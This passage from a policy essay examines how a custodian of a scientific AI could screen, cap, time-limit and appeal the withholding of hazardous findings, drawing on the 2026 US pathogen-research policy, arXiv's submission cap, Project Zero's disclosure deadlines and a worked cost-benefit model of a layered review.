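2. If it could, the researcher and a committee of at least five experts at the same institution weigh the risks and benefits.
3. If an agency is considering funding the project, they write a full assessment and a safety plan.
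4. A single national body reviews these and makes a recommendation, within 90 days if practicable. Urgent cases get 30 days.

The national body may also audit up to 25% of the statements that a project carries no such risk, though this wording also allows it to audit none. A researcher or institution that makes a false statement can lose up to five years of federal life-science funding. If the body audits a random 25% each year, a laboratory that files one false statement a year has a 68% chance of having at least one audited within four years (1 − 0.75⁴).

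A proposal with a harmless purpose can still lead to a dangerous finding. Australian researchers trying to control plagues of mice added a gene to mousepox, hoping to make a virus that would leave the animals infertile. The altered virus killed even some vaccinated mice. When the researchers published the result in 2001, people worried that a similar change could help smallpox overcome its vaccine. A careful reviewer might have foreseen part of the danger, because earlier work had suggested that the gene might weaken the immune response. But a reviewer with hundreds of proposals to read could easily have approved this one as pest control.

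The 2026 policy requires researchers to stop immediately if their work may have unexpectedly crossed into the banned category, and to report it within 24 hours. This works only if they notice the danger, though the policy includes penalties for failing to recognise it. A custodian could have software compare each answer with what the reviewers expected when they approved the question. If a question about pest control produced a way to evade a vaccine, the answer would go to an expert. The custodian would then have to guard a dangerous file, but nobody outside would have read it.

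Vague questions are harder to review. If the AI is told to search a DNA database for anything unusual, the custodian can predict little about what it will find and would still have to review the answers.

The US rules have also delayed work that was probably safe. Agencies suspended 40 projects in 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis, and the projects remain on hold, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese article on the policy. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable, so it's unlikely to cause a sudden pandemic, although a drug-resistant strain could still do great harm.

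The American Society for Microbiology, whose journals screen manuscripts for misuse, warned that the bans would make it harder to respond to outbreaks. One of its officers wanted the government to pay for safer facilities and training instead, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. The society represents scientists who could lose funding, but its members also know the work best. The policy does allow essential medical products to be developed.

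The suspension lasts until agencies issue detailed guidance and set up the new reviews. One passage of the policy gives them 120 days to issue the guidance and another gives them 180, so the deadline is either mid-November 2026 or mid-January 2027. No announcement of the guidance had been found by early December.

Ninety days is also slow compared with the pace of an AI. OpenAI's model took about three hours on average to produce each October result, so it could produce about 720 in a row while a reviewer considered one question. A custodian would need a much quicker procedure for most questions.

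Most of a scientific AI's work falls outside the US policy. The policy doesn't prohibit purely computational research, even the design of new biological agents, unless it involves a country, institution or person of concern. The rules apply once someone proposes to make the design in a laboratory. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the White House will have a group of agencies monitor AI in biology instead of banning funds for it. The policy therefore concentrates on the laboratory, where an accident could happen. But once a design is public, it can reach laboratories that no US agency funds.

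### Limiting output to what reviewers can handle

A custodian could have the AI produce only as many findings as reviewers can judge. If 20 experts each judge five findings a week, the limit might be 90, which leaves some time for difficult cases. The AI would work on the most valuable questions first. The limit would also reduce what a thief could steal, because a backlog of unreviewed findings might contain several dangerous ones.

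In October 2026 the preprint server arXiv tried a limit of its own. Its volunteer moderators check papers for suitability, not danger, but they too had more to read than they could manage. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that submissions rose from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026, and that the latest month's papers generated almost 9,000 support tickets. CERN Courier reported that the number of papers held for closer review had risen even faster than the rejection rate.

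From 1 October, arXiv temporarily limited each submitter to two papers a month while it improved its tools and procedures. It still received a record 42,152 papers that month, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That was 4% more than in September. Submissions might have risen faster without the limit, but one month's figures aren't enough to tell.

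The limit applies to each submitter, so it doesn't cap the total. If 21,076 people submitted two papers each, they would match the October record. The limit also doesn't apply to co-authors. An astronomer who blogs as telescoper (2026) expected large collaborations to get around it by having different members submit. Avasthi (2026) pointed out that paper mills, businesses that mass-produce papers for sale, can do the same. A researcher with three finished papers and no co-authors has to wait to submit the third.

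A custodian controls the AI, so it can avoid these problems by capping the AI's total output. The cap has to count findings rather than papers, because otherwise somebody can put five findings into one paper and the reviewers will have as much to read as before.

Avasthi objected mainly that the limit lets the supply of human reviewers set the pace of science. Avasthi wanted arXiv to build better software instead, and to handle papers faster if they link their claims to data, code and other records of the work. This would help moderators more than hazard reviewers, because such records are evidence that a result is real but don't show whether it is safe.

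Slowing down a medical AI could delay cures. If an AI could produce 1,000 findings a week and the limit is 90, people lose 91% of the findings. They lose less of the benefit if the custodian chooses well. For example, if the best 90 questions account for half of the total value, choosing them means losing only the other half. But people often can't tell which questions will matter. Few would have ranked the bacterial repeats behind CRISPR near the top.

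A limit also applies only to those who accept it. If four companies have equally productive AIs and one cuts its output by 90%, the total falls by only 22.5%. Even the NSA's reported request for a pause in cryptography research went to just three American companies.

Government rules have similar gaps. The US biology policy binds institutions that receive federal life-science money and only encourages others to follow it. CIDRAP noted, however, that officials will explore rules for private research. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* identifies the same gap in new rules for checking DNA orders and calls on Congress to close it.

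Limits on research make most sense for a narrow, dangerous subject in which one custodian is far ahead, or in which the few organisations able to do the work all agree to them. A general limit on one company's science would give up many benefits for little protection.

### Withholding for a fixed term

A custodian could give each withheld finding a release date and publish it then unless somebody makes a written case for renewing the hold. Under an open-ended hold, the work falls instead on whoever wants the finding released.

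Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, has set deadlines for fixing them since 2014. It normally publishes the details of a flaw 90 days after reporting it to the software's maker, but allows extra time for users to install a fix if one is ready. By mid-2019 makers had fixed about 96% of the flaws before the deadline. The deadline probably made them work faster, although they would have fixed many of the flaws anyway.

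The policy has also led the team to publish flaws too early. In January 2015 the team published a flaw in Windows two days before Microsoft planned to release a fix, although Microsoft had asked it to wait. This gave attackers a head start of only a couple of days. Releasing a method for making a virus more contagious on a fixed schedule would be a much bigger problem, because there might still be no treatment by then.

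How long a finding stays secret should therefore depend on the hazard. A software flaw might stay secret for 90 days, while a new toxin might stay secret until a treatment exists, with a review every year. For the few findings that could cause mass death, a missed renewal should trigger review by a senior reviewer instead of automatic publication. Reviewers will be tempted to put every doubtful case in this category, so the custodian should define it narrowly and publish how many findings it contains.

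Renewals also take time. If reviewers renew a constant share of the cases each time they come up, then on average:

renewal decisions per withheld finding = 1 / (1 − share renewed)

Suppose a custodian withholds 200 new findings a year for one-year terms. If reviewers renew half of the expiring cases, each finding needs two decisions on average, and reviewers eventually make 400 decisions a year. If they renew 95%, each finding needs 20 decisions, and the total grows to 4,000 a year. Twenty experts could judge only about 5,200 findings a year in total, so at that rate renewals would take up most of their time.

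Longer withholding terms mean fewer renewals but delay the release of harmless findings. A renewal should take less time than a new case if the first reviewer recorded why they withheld the finding and what would make it safe to release. For example, if they withheld it because a hospital system had no patch, the next reviewer only has to check whether the system has one now.

Renewal could become a habit, as it has for patent secrecy orders. To prevent this, a custodian could require a different person to approve each renewal and give a new reason if the old one no longer applies.

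### Independent appeals and published error rates

A vaccine researcher who needs a withheld result may not be able to wait for its release date. An outside panel could hear the researcher's appeal sooner. But the US government's appeals panel clears its backlog very slowly, so a custodian would need a different way to handle large numbers of appeals.

Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals about posts on Facebook and Instagram, deals with a similar problem by choosing a few important cases. By the end of 2021 it had received more than a million appeals and decided 20, overruling the company in 14. The board picks difficult cases, so these figures don't show how often Meta's decisions are wrong overall. It publishes its reasons, and one ruling can affect how Meta treats many similar posts.

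Appeals also depend on someone knowing there is a decision to challenge. A memoirist knows what the reviewers removed, but people outside an AI company may not know that a finding exists. The custodian could publish a list of withheld findings by subject, though for some findings the subject alone would be a useful clue. A panel could avoid this by rejudging a random sample of withheld findings without waiting for a complaint.

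Nobody is likely to appeal against a release, so a panel that heard only appeals would push the custodian towards releasing more. The panel should also judge a random sample of released findings, and the custodian should publish the error rates for both withheld and released findings.

Official reporting on risky biology has become slightly more open. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported that Lipsitch gave the government's 2024 policy an A minus but was disappointed that the public would not get detailed information about the risky research. The 2026 policy requires the national review body to publish a yearly report on its recommendations, without sensitive details, but does not require it to estimate how often they are wrong.

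Publishing error rates could also help attackers. A malicious reader who learned that the review had missed many hazards in one branch of virology would know where to look. Combining the figures for all subjects and publishing them a year late would reduce this risk but not remove it, because the released findings would still be public.

### Combining the designs

Suppose an AI produces 10,000 findings, 10 of them hazardous (both figures are invented). Rules first release the findings on subjects considered safe, without anyone reading them. Software then releases the findings it rates as very likely safe and passes the rest to experts.

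| Stage | Findings it handles | Findings it releases | Hazards among those releases | Harmless findings it withholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject rules | 10,000 | 8,000 | 1 | 0 |
| Software | 2,000 | 1,700 | 1 | 0 |
| Experts | 300 | 263 | 1 | 30 |
| Total | 10,000 | 9,963 | 3 | 30 |

The experts see 8 of the 10 hazards and catch 7. They read only 3% of the findings. This would take 20 experts three weeks at one expert-day per finding, or about 11 weeks at the lattice panel's estimated pace.

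If the experts read all 10,000 findings at one expert-day each and made mistakes at the same rates, they would need 100 weeks. They would miss about 1.25 hazards, compared with 3 under the combined system, but would withhold about 1,026 harmless findings, compared with 30. The combined system therefore greatly reduces both the reading and the number of harmless findings withheld, but misses roughly two more hazards. That may well be acceptable for software flaws, but it probably isn't for pathogens that could start a pandemic.

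Each stage lets one hazard through, but some of these hazards take much less work to find than others. The next table shows the average effect of four possible changes, assuming any new check makes mistakes independently and at the same rates as before.

| Change | Extra expert readings | Extra hazards caught | Extra harmless findings withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| A second expert reads the 263 findings that experts released | 263 | 0.88 | 27 |
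| Software also screens the 8,000 findings released by subject | 1,174 | 0.78 | 121 |
| Experts read the 1,700 findings that software released | 1,700 | 0.88 | 175 |
| Experts read the 8,000 findings released by subject | 8,000 | 0.88 | 822 |

A second expert reading is the best improvement to make first. It takes about 300 readings for each extra hazard caught, compared with about 1,500 for the extra software screen and more than 9,000 for having experts read all the supposedly safe subjects. It takes fewer readings because the hazard that the first experts missed is among 263 findings, while the one that the rules missed is among 8,000.

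The advantage shrinks if experts tend to miss the same hazards. With a correlation of 0.5 between their misses, the second expert would catch a hazard the first had missed only about 44% of the time, and the design would take around 600 readings per hazard. That is still fewer than the other changes in the table would take. To keep the correlation low, the second expert should have a different speciality and should not see the first one's opinion.

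The second reading also withholds 27 more harmless findings. By the earlier rule for weighing harms, and leaving aside the experts' time, this is worth it if releasing a hazard does more than about 31 times as much harm as withholding a harmless finding. If an appeals panel could release findings by itself and reconsidered all 37 withheld findings with the same error rates as the experts, it would release about 27 of the 30 harmless ones but also an average of 0.88 hazards. For the most dangerous subjects, the panel should therefore have more time or better evidence than the first reviewers before it overrules them.

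Next, the custodian could try a stricter software screen on the safe subjects. If it flagged only 1% of those 8,000 findings and caught the hazard half the time, experts would need about 180 readings for each extra hazard caught, even fewer than with a second expert reading. But nobody knows whether software could do this well on subjects where hazards are so rare and unfamiliar.

Reviewing questions before asking them would help at every stage. If the custodian refused to ask the questions that would have produced 2 of the 10 hazards, an average of 2.4 hazards would escape instead of 3, with the same error rates. The custodian would also lose all the harmless findings that those questions would have produced.

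The number of hazards that the subject rules release is the hardest figure to check, because nobody reads those findings. A random audit of 300 of the 8,000 findings would have only a 4% chance of finding the one hazard. Before relying on the rules, the custodian should test them with planted hazards with harmless-looking titles.
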